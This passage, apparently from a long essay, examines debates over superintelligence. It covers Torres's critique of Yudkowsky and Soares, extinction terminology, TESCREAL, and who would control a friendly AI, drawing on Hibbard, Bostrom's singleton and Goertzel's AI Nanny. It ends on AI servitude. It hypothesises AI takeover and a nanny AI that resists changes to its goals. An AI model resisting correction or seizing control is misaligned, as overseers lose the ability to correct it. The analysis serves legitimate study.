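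If this is right, an uncontrolled superintelligence would wipe out our species, and a controlled one would help posthumans supplant it. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban. Like Yampolskiy, Torres thinks nobody could keep a superintelligence under control for long, but the argument about posthumans is meant to hold even if somebody could.

### Terminal and final extinction

Much of the argument depends on two terms that Torres takes from the academic literature. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out, whatever comes afterwards. Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out without leaving any posthuman successors. Here is how the terms apply to four possible futures:

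| What happens | Terminal extinction | Final extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills everyone and there are no successors | Yes | Yes |
| Posthumans kill the last ordinary humans | Yes | No |
| Everyone gradually chooses to become posthuman | Yes | No |
| Some people become posthuman and others stay as they are | No | No |

Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and that they count posthuman descendants as part of humanity. If so, they would not consider humanity extinct after posthumans killed the last ordinary humans, but nearly everyone who picks up a book about human extinction would.

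But the two terms describe only who is left at the end, so a massacre and a change that everyone chose get the same answers in the table. Someone who does not mind terminal extinction in itself can still object to murder. To show that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care what happens to living people, Torres needs more evidence than their fondness for posthumans.

The word "posthuman" is also a problem because its widest sense covers some machines that were never human, perhaps including a superintelligence that killed everyone. On that reading, the killing would not count as final extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to object to it. They wrote a book warning about it, so they must care what the successors are like, and not only whether there are any. Torres quotes them as writing that humanity should not go extinct and "be replaced by something bleak", which suggests the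 same thing.

### What MIRI and Yudkowsky have said

Torres's best evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately want superintelligence comes from their own institute, MIRI. In a post on its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. A footnote adds that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential", and that humanity should build them, but only once it knows how to do so safely. Torres quotes the footnote fairly. It shows that the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, needs a qualification, such as "if anyone builds it before people know how to make it safe".

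Torres also claims that the authors want to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible", but the evidence is against this. The word "someday" appears in the footnote, which is attached to a demand for a worldwide shutdown. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quoted another of the institute's footnotes, which fits Bostrom's report that Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence first. They think people are not yet clever enough to attempt alignment and should leave it to smarter "(trans)humans", perhaps uploaded ones.

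The book's website gives a reason for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?* People usually learn by trying and failing, but failing with a superintelligence would be too dangerous. Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellite clocks could show the discrepancies it explains. People with more of this rare ability might get alignment right without first learning from a series of disasters.

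This plan partly reverses the order of events that Torres describes. Enhanced humans would come before the superintelligence and help make it safe, instead of being created by it. The plan's proponents are therefore in less of a hurry than Torres says, but transhumanism is more central to their thinking, since they hope it will help them survive as well as shape what comes afterwards.

Torres's other evidence comes from interviews with Yudkowsky. In November 2024, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, a conversation of more than four hours with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, much of it about whether advanced AI threatens human existence. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as telling Wolfram that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism"; he was worried that the organism would not be better. He evidently does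 not object to replacement as such. He does not say in this remark whether the replacement would be voluntary, which most people would want to know before deciding whether to be alarmed.

Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, is about what should come after humans and how people might create a "worthy successor". According to Torres, Yudkowsky said in an interview with Faggella, released in January 2025, that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get superintelligences who cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. Torres reports that Yudkowsky also denied that people face any such choice. Yet Torres then writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, and later leaves out the conditions that it be the only way and a reliable one.

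The conditions matter because they turn the remark into a thought experiment. Ozy Brennan, a writer who had replied to Torres's earlier work, thought Torres often made too much of thought experiments. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that moral philosophers constantly discuss repugnant choices, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building. They do this to find out where people's intuitions conflict with their principles, and they mostly ignore the results in their daily lives.

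Brennan admits that rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky, are unusual in acting on some of their philosophical conclusions, which makes such remarks more dangerous from them than from a professor. Yudkowsky's answer does imply that, if forced to choose, he would give up everyone now alive to ensure that the future contained minds of the right kind. Many people would refuse, and they are entitled to take note of his answer. But the interview was subtitled "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway", and Yudkowsky recommends that path because he thinks the present one will kill everybody, so he is not planning such a sacrifice.

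Torres takes the longest quotation from a question-and-answer session on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* gives the whole exchange. One of the hosts asked Yudkowsky to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years, coexisting with a superintelligence, and to explain how it had happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence". Torres leaves out Yudkowsky's prediction that somebody would have solved alignment and that, if any humans were alive, the superintelligences were being "quite nice to them".

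Yudkowsky then wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children if people could have transhuman ones instead. He saw the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, but compared deliberately having an ordinary child to having a "very crippled child" when one could have had a healthy one. He pictured the happy future as beings of light enjoying themselves in a computer powered by the sun. He added that people might feel enough sentiment for the Earth to "clear all the humans off" and keep it as a park.

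Torres cuts three qualifications from these remarks. Yudkowsky said with a laugh that he had friends who disagreed with him strongly about whether humans should remain in their present form. He said that the sun might be maintained past its natural life so that the park could last longer. He also claimed that this future had always been the point for everyone who had been in the field a long time, then corrected himself to "maybe not literally everyone", but "the whole old crew". Torres applies the claim to everyone in AI safety, including people who joined long after the old crew and may never have heard of the Extropians.

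The park sounds worse in Torres's article than in the transcript. Yudkowsky had just mentioned taking the sun apart, so he seems to be contrasting a preserved Earth with one dismantled for materials or energy. If the superintelligences are nice, clearing people off the planet presumably means moving them elsewhere, not killing them. That would still be an eviction, and it is fair to criticize him for not saying what would happen to a farmer who wanted to stay.

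The full context does not soften the remark about children. If everyone came to share Yudkowsky's doubts, nobody would have ordinary children, and *Homo sapiens* would dwindle to those who had chosen eternal youth without upgrades. Torres is right that Yudkowsky's happy future contains few humans like us, and perhaps none in the long run. Torres has less support for treating this as a wish to get rid of the humans who already exist. Torres attributes the same views to Soares, but these interviews are evidence only about Yudkowsky.

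### Whether the book is a mask

Torres writes that over 230 pages the authors carefully avoid revealing the worldview behind their warnings. But they describe it publicly in *Losing the Future*, a page on the book's website. They write there that they don't know that they care much whether, in a billion years, "humans or our descendants or our creations have two eyes or five eyes". They want the galaxies to be full of beings who care about one another and have fun.

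Most of that page describes what they fear instead. Ten thousand years from now, every star within ten thousand light years might have a shell around it to collect its energy, with nobody there to be happy about it. They guess that a superintelligence would not need consciousness, and put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent. Even a machine that valued happiness might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, which they would consider a tragedy. They also address readers who worry that protecting human life means selfishly putting today's minds before those of the future. They would not think to reassure these readers unless they took the interests of posthumans seriously.

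MIRI had announced the division of labour in advance, in a 2024 post that proposed a short book for general audiences and an online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. Torres's word "mask" therefore seems too strong. Torres also mentions, as a joke at the authors' expense, that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings because it expects the world to end first. If that is the reason, it suggests that the institute believes its warnings.

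Still, most people who buy a bestseller will not read its online supplement, and MIRI set itself a high standard of candour. In the same post, it complained that other organisations offered the public a "watered-down" message, and promised to be "direct and blunt and honest". It also said that policymakers must understand that misaligned AI would kill everyone, "including their children". A politician moved by that appeal might want to know that one of the book's authors doubts whether people should go on having ordinary human children once there is an alternative. If Torres is right that the book doesn't mention this, it leaves out something relevant to whether readers would trust its authors with decisions about the distant future.

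### The TESCREAL bundle and eugenics

The article makes a narrower version of an accusation that Torres had already made against much of the AI industry. In 2024, Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. They wanted to explain why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a "presumably all-knowing system". Gebru and Torres blamed an outlook shared by seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

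Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Brennan says cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism, and describes both as the hope of settling space and creating or becoming many kinds of posthuman. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible using reason and evidence.

The paper traces this outlook to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to the summary on the Distributed AI Research Institute's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the eugenicists' racism, classism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In this account, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the people who build them talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

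Transhumanism has a documented link to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" and was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. But someone can use Huxley's word without sharing his politics, and modern transhumanists condemn the coercive programmes of the early eugenicists. Yudkowsky's comparison of ordinary and disabled children is better evidence of continuity than the link to Huxley, because it ranks possible children by their abilities, as eugenicists did. He did not suggest forcing parents to choose the enhanced child, but many people object to the ranking even without coercion.

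The claim about accountability does not depend on intellectual ancestry. Suppose a company sells software that unfairly rejects disabled job applicants. If its executives answer every complaint by talking about their work to protect humanity from superintelligence, they are changing the subject, whether or not their ideas descend from Huxley's. The DAIR page also points readers to a *Prospect* article in which Ethan Zuckerman argues that the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, crowds out more important questions about whom AI systems include and exclude. The charge of evading accountability fits a company that profits from AI much better than it fits MIRI, which is asking governments to shut down the industry's most ambitious projects.

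Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to give up on AGI and work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. This is sensible for most purposes, since engineers can test a system that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays. But a clearly defined task can still be dangerous. In the Bankless session, Yudkowsky gave the example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. Few tasks are better defined, yet he thought that a machine powerful enough to do it could also destroy the world. A rule about defined tasks must therefore also limit capability. Gebru and Torres presumably have modest systems in mind, which do not raise this problem.

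Brennan mainly objects that people can share assumptions without sharing beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. An outsider might usefully name what the two parties share, but would be wrong to infer that they agree about taxes. Similarly, an effective altruist may worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and Brennan thinks Torres too often treats the seven movements as a single creed.

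The paper seems to be more careful. A digest of it by Globaia includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views it describes, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. The paper's claim is about the ideologies that drive the race to build AGI, while Brennan's complaint applies mainly to the way Torres writes about individuals. Brennan's own list also partly supports Torres, because alongside factual assumptions such as "Human minds are not unique" it includes the goal Torres objects to, that "intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars". In another article, quoted on the DAIR page, Torres similarly described effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future as "more or less identical".

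Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who think that AI might drive humanity extinct in thirty years will worry more about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Yet Brennan concludes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. These claims conflict, but each is right about part of the dispute. How much effort to spend on AI rather than the climate depends largely on the facts, but two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to want a posthuman future. Torres's 2025 article makes this clearer than Torres's earlier work did, because it agrees with Yudkowsky that uncontrolled superintelligence would be deadly and still rejects what he hopes for.

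### Chosen change and replacement

Torres wants people to value the human species "as an end in itself", and so regards its disappearance as a loss however it happens. But how it happens matters a great deal. If a treatment that makes people posthuman became available in 2200, and everyone chose to take it over the next century, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying as a result. If instead half of humanity took the treatment and then let the other half starve, the species would also disappear, but through a crime.

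The first story may still be sad. When the last speakers of a language raise their children in another one, nobody has wronged anyone, but something valuable is lost. Torres can reasonably feel this way about *Homo sapiens*. Such a loss is a reason to hope that some people refuse the treatment, and perhaps to help them, but it is a much weaker objection than the word "extinction" suggests.

Real choices would probably fall between the two stories. People might take the treatment because no employer would hire them without it. Parents would choose for their children, who can't consent to being enhanced or to being left as they are. If most people came to see ordinary children as disabled, parents who wanted an ordinary child could face a good deal of pressure even if no law forbade it.

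People who declined would also need a place to live and resources to live on. By Bostrom's estimates in *Astronomical Waste*, a star could support a thousand trillion times as many simulated minds as biological humans. Anyone who only added up lives would find it very hard to justify leaving a star to the biological humans, so Torres's fear that posthumans would push our species aside has some basis. Yudkowsky, by contrast, imagines keeping the whole Earth as a park out of sentiment. But an offer to let people stay as they are means little unless they can rely on keeping the resources they need, and he did not say who would guarantee that.

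### Whether the motive affects the risk

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of criticism in the Bankless session, before Torres wrote the article. He said that nobody can find out how the world works by psychoanalysing the people who talk about it. He asked listeners to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a billion pounds of laundry detergent. These weapons produce gold, but one that is too large will set fire to the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate the exact limit. Private laboratories are making the gold and don't want to hear warnings about the atmosphere. Whether it catches fire depends on the physics, not on the hopes of the person giving the warning.

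He is right about the physics, but most of the audience can't check it and must decide whom to believe. MIRI acknowledges that some policymakers lack the background to verify its claims or even to reason deeply about them. People in that position have good reason to ask what an expert wants, just as a patient might ask whether the surgeon is paid per operation.

Torres lists several of Yudkowsky's failed predictions. In 1996 he expected the Singularity in 2021, and later he thought his own institute would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. These failures are good reasons to distrust his dates, but they count for less against the book's main claim, which is about what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, not when that will happen.

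Someone who wants a posthuman future and expects superintelligence to help bring it about has a reason to play down the danger. Yudkowsky set out to speed up AI development but now wants governments to stop it, so if his hopes have distorted his judgement, they probably haven't made him exaggerate the danger.

They might have made him too confident that somebody will eventually learn to make it safe. Torres quotes the book's claim that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle" and sees no reason to accept it. The suspicion about motives has some force here, since a transhumanist would strongly want the claim to be true. But that is only a reason to examine the claim more closely, because a wish can lead someone to believe a true statement as easily as a false one.

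A review of the book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, finds the main thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Knowing Yudkowsky's hopes for the future does not help answer any of them. Torres addresses the first by citing Yampolskiy and agrees with Yudkowsky on the second.

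### The case for control without transhumanism

Torres's own position and Russell and Norvig's textbook, which recommends designing friendly machines without advocating immortality, both show that people can fear an uncontrolled superintelligence without wanting a posthuman future. Lawfare's reviewer places Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) in the same line of works on catastrophic AI risk as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A parent who wants her children to grow up and have ordinary children of their own has as much reason as any transhumanist to worry about a machine that might use their bodies as material for computers.

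Anyone who wants to justify building a controlled superintelligence without appealing to transhumanist benefits must name other benefits, and there are many candidates. A machine that cured malaria and made clean energy cheap would help people who don't want to become posthuman. The case for building it would then depend on whether such benefits are worth the risk.

Another reason to study control does not depend on any benefits. A ban might fail, and if some government or company is likely to build a superintelligence eventually, it would be better if somebody had already worked out how to make it safe. Yudkowsky's modest example of the strawberries reflects this reasoning. He told the Bankless hosts that the immediate problem was how to get a machine to do one powerful thing without destroying the world, rather than how to convey the subtleties of human values to it. He wanted that one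 thing to stop the next machine from destroying the world. This goal is very different from coherent extrapolated volition, and a person could support it while hoping that humans never change.

Brennan noticed that Torres criticised Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce a treaty with military strikes, even at some risk of nuclear war, but supported a moratorium that would presumably also need some threat of force. Torres would have to explain how a permanent ban could avoid this problem, but the 2025 article repeats the criticism without saying how to enforce the ban. A permanent ban would also have to hold for longer than a temporary one, while the banned machines would probably become easier to build as hardware improved.

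Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, because Torres once called for slowing or halting innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, and that premature babies still depend on machines to keep them alive. This is a strong objection to ending innovation, but a person can oppose superintelligence and still support medical technology such as incubators. The proposal in the 2025 article is to ban superintelligence and spend the money on things such as health care and the climate.

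Torres and MIRI could sign the same treaty for now. But if researchers later announced that they had learned to build a superintelligence safely, MIRI would want to build it, provided it believed them, while Torres would refuse even if the claim were true. The other signatories would then have to decide whether they wanted the future that such a machine made possible, and it would matter very much that some of the treaty's first supporters had been looking forward to a world without ordinary human children.

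## Who would hold the controls

People who agreed to build a safe superintelligence would still have to decide whose orders or values it should follow. The political objection to friendly AI is that this decision could give somebody power over everyone else. Even if a machine is safe for its owner because it reliably does what the owner wants, other people's safety still depends on the owner's goodwill.

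Rulers have always depended on soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. An obedient superintelligence could do all their work without ever refusing. Solving the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence could therefore worsen the political problem of tyranny, because a tyrant has little use for a machine that nobody can control.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2005), the University of Wisconsin scientist who criticised CEV, thought such machines were more likely to rule on behalf of a human elite than for themselves. He argued that the long trend towards equality, from the end of slavery to the spread of democracy, rests partly on people being about equally intelligent. A person can know about 200 others well, but a superintelligent machine might know everyone in the world, which would give it great power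 to predict and manipulate economics and politics. Comments on the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* use the term "1% machine" for a machine that serves the most powerful 1 per cent of humanity.

The historian Michael Bess thinks people should not build superintelligent machines unless they can show that the machines are reliably stable and obedient. But in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), he doubts that people will wait, because the machines "will confer immense power on their creators". Obedient machines would only make that power easier for their creators to use.

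### One machine and three owners

If an American company owned a superintelligence that safely carried out every order, it might develop a millet that survives drought and sell the seed to Amina, a millet farmer in Niger. She could be better off. But no other company could compete with this one, so it could charge whatever she was able to pay, and officials in her government would have little hope of regulating a company that could outwit them all.

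If a state owns the machine, its first tasks may well be military. The government might give the seed to friendly countries and withhold it from the rest, so Amina's harvest would depend on her country's foreign policy.

An elected body would be better for its own voters, who could vote out leaders for misusing the machine, unless the leaders had already used it to win every future election. Amina could vote only if the body represented the whole world, and even then a majority could neglect Niger. Hibbard wanted to prevent this kind of majority tyranny by having machines try hardest to help the least happy people. Amina would then rely on the machine's goals to protect her from the people in charge of it.

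### Whether there is anything to fight over

Hibbard (2003) had already raised the political objection in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He expected many researchers to want an AI that served everyone, but thought their employers would choose its goals. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. A researcher who made a breakthrough would publish it, sell it or lose it to the government, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He also expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers that only wealthy organisations could afford.

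Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in a message headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity, and that anyone without this knowledge would probably destroy the world, whatever values they intended. He thought the real danger was people getting the definitions wrong, and that anyone fighting over an AI's values was fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

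However, someone who knows how to build a fair machine may not want to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", and added that he was not for sale at any price. This may be reassuring about some researchers, but Hibbard argued that researchers would not make the decision.

Yudkowsky's argument works best if a machine that serves one person is as hard to build as one that is friendly to everyone. The machine that serves one person may be easier to build, since its owner can tell it what he wants, while the friendly one needs something like CEV to combine billions of people's wishes. There could then be a period when a company can build an obedient superintelligence but nobody can build a friendly one, and the political objection would be strongest during that period.

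The two men also imagined different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky was concerned with a single system that rapidly improves itself. If AI developed gradually, and officials could understand how different designs would affect society, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". But rapid change would leave no time to pass laws once it began, which is a reason to pass them early if they can do any good.

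### Regulation and public funding

Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a good outcome. Hibbard tried to name one in the same discussion on 29 May 2003, but warned that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

Under his rule, any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, or 25 times the speed of the computing centre he used as an illustration.

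In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above this limit. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and treaties would provide for international inspectors like those who monitor nuclear technology. In a milder version, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

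Yudkowsky replied with a version of his smiley-face objection, that a machine could satisfy the rule by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy". Hibbard answered that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

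Yudkowsky had a point, because a mistaken law would force every licensed project to make the same mistake. But he was objecting to the goal Hibbard chose, and inspectors and chip certificates could enforce a different rule, including a ban. The international halt that MIRI now wants would presumably need similar enforcement, and while the halt lasted, no one could own a superintelligence.

The legal scholar John McGinnis preferred public funding to regulation. He proposed that governments speed up research on friendly AI through a body like the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advance AI and provide safeguards. He thought such panels could deal with technical questions too subtle for bureaucratic rules.

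This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about ignorant legislators better than Hibbard's rule does, though MIRI in its early years preferred to keep governments out entirely. It does less about power, because a scientist with a public grant might still sell the results to one of Hibbard's wealthy organisations. Taxpayers would then pay for a machine that somebody else controlled. Public funding would help Amina only if it came with conditions on who could own the results.

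Hibbard was puzzled that the Singularity Institute wanted strict constraints on the design of AI but saw no value in politics. He asked how anyone could enforce the constraints without the force of government, and whether the institute planned to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world first.

### Bostrom's singleton

A friendly AI that took control of the world would be a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this power as one that can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic could be one too. Even a moral code could count, if everyone followed it and it coordinated the whole world's behaviour.

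Bostrom thought a singleton could be useful because it could solve global coordination problems. Two countries in an arms race might both be better off stopping, but neither will stop unless it can trust the other. A power above them could make both stop. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or keep competition from shaping future generations in terrible ways.

He also thought a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. The first state, group or person to gain superintelligence might use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. The winner might then become a singleton anyway, but one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This is a good reason to decide who will hold power before the machine exists, but only if the people deciding include some of those who would otherwise lose.

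The main disadvantage of a singleton is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. People can sometimes leave a badly run country, and its neighbours may overtake it or show its citizens that life could be better, but nobody could leave a singleton. Surveillance and mind control might also let a bad one last for ever, though Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within it.

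Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. People have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations, and reliable lie detection could make central control easier. A group with a decisive lead in AI could also stop everyone else from catching up. But he noted that encryption might make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

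The historical trend is weak evidence, since many empires have broken up and the United Nations is nowhere near governing the world. The argument from a decisive lead is stronger, but it depends on how quickly AI develops. If several groups advance at a similar pace, perhaps none will ever be able to stop the others.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed something like a temporary singleton, a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and command a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing dangerous technologies and helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

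Goertzel thought nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that ever smaller groups would be able to do ever more damage with it. He also believed that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. He agreed with people who called the idea odious, but said that government was odious too and still necessary.

The plan would remove one of the main reasons to hurry, since an AI nanny could prevent the deaths that Bostrom attributed to delay. When someone complained that researchers might solve the problem in 20 years and then have to wait another 180, Goertzel replied that patience was a virtue and that nobody would be dying in the meantime.

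Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that a nanny would be so much easier to build. According to the GreaterWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel's own requirement that the nanny avoid actions a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance supports their doubt. It would therefore have to predict what billions of people would think about plans they had never heard of, which is a large part of what makes CEV difficult.

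The nanny would also strongly resist changes to its goals. Goertzel wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood those goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He answered only "Oops" when someone asked what would happen if people discovered a fatal flaw in the approach after switching the nanny on.

Setting up a nanny would require either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission. The builders might also secretly make it obey only them. Goertzel thought they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password. But people might torture honest builders too, since they could not prove there was no password. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is more sensible. But it would need a good deal of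 trust between governments, and a nanny seems necessary because that trust is lacking.

Amina might do well under an AI nanny, with enough food and no fear of disease. But she would be under constant surveillance and would have to take the 200-year limit on trust. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

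### Carrico on superintelligence and democracy

The critic Dale Carrico, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that talk about superintelligence was bad for democracy whether or not anyone built it. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) attacked the belief that technology will become god-like or make people god-like, a belief that the essay's introduction calls "fundamentally undemocratic". In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) distinguished actual technologies, which have many different effects, from "technology" as a myth that hides the politics. He thought people achieve progress through social struggle, and objected to treating it as destiny.

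Whether a new malaria vaccine helps Amina depends on who owns the patent, who pays for the doses and whether there is a clinic near her village. People who expect technology to abolish disease by itself may not bother to argue about these political questions. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, Carrico wrote that transhumanist ideas had a "deranging influence" on public discussion because they aroused panic and greed and oversimplified technological change.

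According to another critique, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010), most transhumanists are liberal democrats, but their belief in government by reason can also justify authoritarian rule by experts.

A reader using the name Utilitarian answered Carrico in the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on Carrico's blog Amor Mundi. The reader agreed that enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing paid too little attention to politics, but thought Carrico was partly complaining that they did not value democracy for its own sake. The reader also insisted that somebody had to examine the substance of the predictions. This is right, because a belief can be bad for public debate and still be true.

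Carrico's criticism applies to Yudkowsky's claim that there is nothing to fight over, because that claim turns a political question into a technical one, but it does not apply to Hibbard. He believed in superintelligence as firmly as Yudkowsky did and concluded that the world needed a mass movement, a regulator and treaties. If superintelligence is possible and the public refuses to discuss it, the people building it will make the decision.

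### Hanson on law and values

Hanson thought people should worry less about the values of future machines and more about the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak robots with low status. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, most experts were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

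Hanson compared the question to choosing a country to retire to. You would look for people you like, low prices and safety from robbery, and would hardly care how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. He thought people could live comfortably among machines far more capable than themselves, provided the machines respected their property. In his view, a law that humans and machines both accept matters most.

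This approach has two advantages: nobody has to hold the controls, and outsiders can check whether a powerful organisation obeys a simple rule more easily than they can check its values. For example, it is easier to find out whether a factory has dumped waste in a river than whether its owners care about the river.

One of Hanson's readers asked what would happen if the machines wanted to turn everything into paperclips. The same reader argued that fair markets had existed only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law must prevent anyone from centralising power. Hanson expected machines to keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans. This could work if there were many machines and none could defeat the rest. But whether a singleton obeyed the law would depend on its values.

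The law might also become hard for ordinary people to understand. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard feared that wealthy people would buy greater intelligence and use it to become wealthier still. The most intelligent would eventually speak languages that others could never learn, and most people would lose any role in society's decisions. If the law were written in such a language, Amina could hardly agree to it.

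Hanson's retirement plan also works best for people who already have savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he conceded that even if the peace holds, people can reasonably fear that richer rivals will outbid them. The law would protect Amina's field, but it would not give her an income once machines could grow millet more cheaply. Hibbard expected that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and thought society would then need a radically different way to distribute wealth.

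## Whether a friendly AI would be a servant or a friend

A superintelligence that grew food for people would work without wages, holidays or any say in the matter. If it is only a tool, this is no more troubling than using a tractor. But if an advanced AI could matter morally for its own sake, people might wrong it by designing it to want what they want, even if they shared the benefits fairly among themselves. Making the AI safer does not answer this servitude objection, because the most reliably friendly AI may also be the most perfect servant.

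### Moral status

A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right. A garden gnome has none, so smashing one wrongs its owner, not the gnome. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that people commonly base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, or on sapience, a set of higher abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. A mouse is sentient, so people need a strong reason to hurt it. Many people think human adults have a higher status because they are also sapient. Human infants are a difficult case for this view because they are not yet sapient.

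Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argued that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experiences, they have the same moral status, even if one has neurons and the other has silicon chips. They compared denying this to racism. They held that origins don't matter either, so a human clone would have the same status as any other baby, and so would a designed being with the same mind. They left open whether a computer could be conscious.

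Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) came to a similar conclusion in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They added that people would probably owe such a being more than they owe a human stranger, because people had made it, and that these duties would be more like a parent's to a child.

### The willing servant

The usual reply to the servitude objection is that slavery is wrong because slaves hate it, whereas a well-designed machine would love its work and so have no frustrated desires.

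*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) considers this reply in its most favourable form. Bales imagines that people create an AI, about as intelligent as a human, to satisfy their desires. It wants to serve and has no desires unrelated to serving. It is happy, never has to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever it liked. Nobody has brainwashed it, since it has wanted to serve for as long as it has existed. Most of what makes human slavery horrible is missing, but Bales still thinks people should not create such a being if they can avoid it.

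This criticism can be applied to friendly AI, even though friendly AI is not supposed to be simply obedient. Bales's typical servant is a machine that treats the fact that a human wants something as a reason to do it. A machine that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do this on behalf of the whole species. Bales would also object to a machine whose goal was to do good rather than to satisfy humans, because he thinks there is something wrong with creating beings to be "mere hammers in the hands of morality".

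### A woman who loves laundry

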